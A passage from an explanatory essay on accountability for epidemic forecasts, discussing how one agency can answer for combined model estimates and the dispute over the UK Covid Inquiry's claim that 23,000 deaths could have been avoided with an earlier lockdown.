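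One person or agency can also be responsible for a forecast that combines several models. McLean signed off SPI-M-O's statements, and the UK Health Security Agency took over the weekly R estimates in July 2021. Similarly, the US National Hurricane Center puts its own name on a forecast drawn from many models. The responsible person or agency can answer for the combined estimate, and ministers for how they use it. This works only if outsiders can see both the estimate and how ministers use it. Hallett recommends that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice during an emergency, along with the minutes of expert groups.

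The UK Covid-19 Inquiry relied on a single team for its best-known number. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England's first wave if the first lockdown had begun a week earlier. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, attributes this figure to Imperial's modelling. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as fact. Heneghan attended Johnson's September meeting and is hardly neutral, but the figure does come from a hypothetical scenario, and SPI-M-O never agreed on how the lockdown's timing affected deaths. Medley considers the evidence clear that the same restrictions, imposed earlier for the same length of time, would have prevented more deaths in the first wave, though a smaller first wave would also have made later ones larger.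 Several teams could model the same earlier lockdown to show how much the 23,000 figure depends on Imperial's model.
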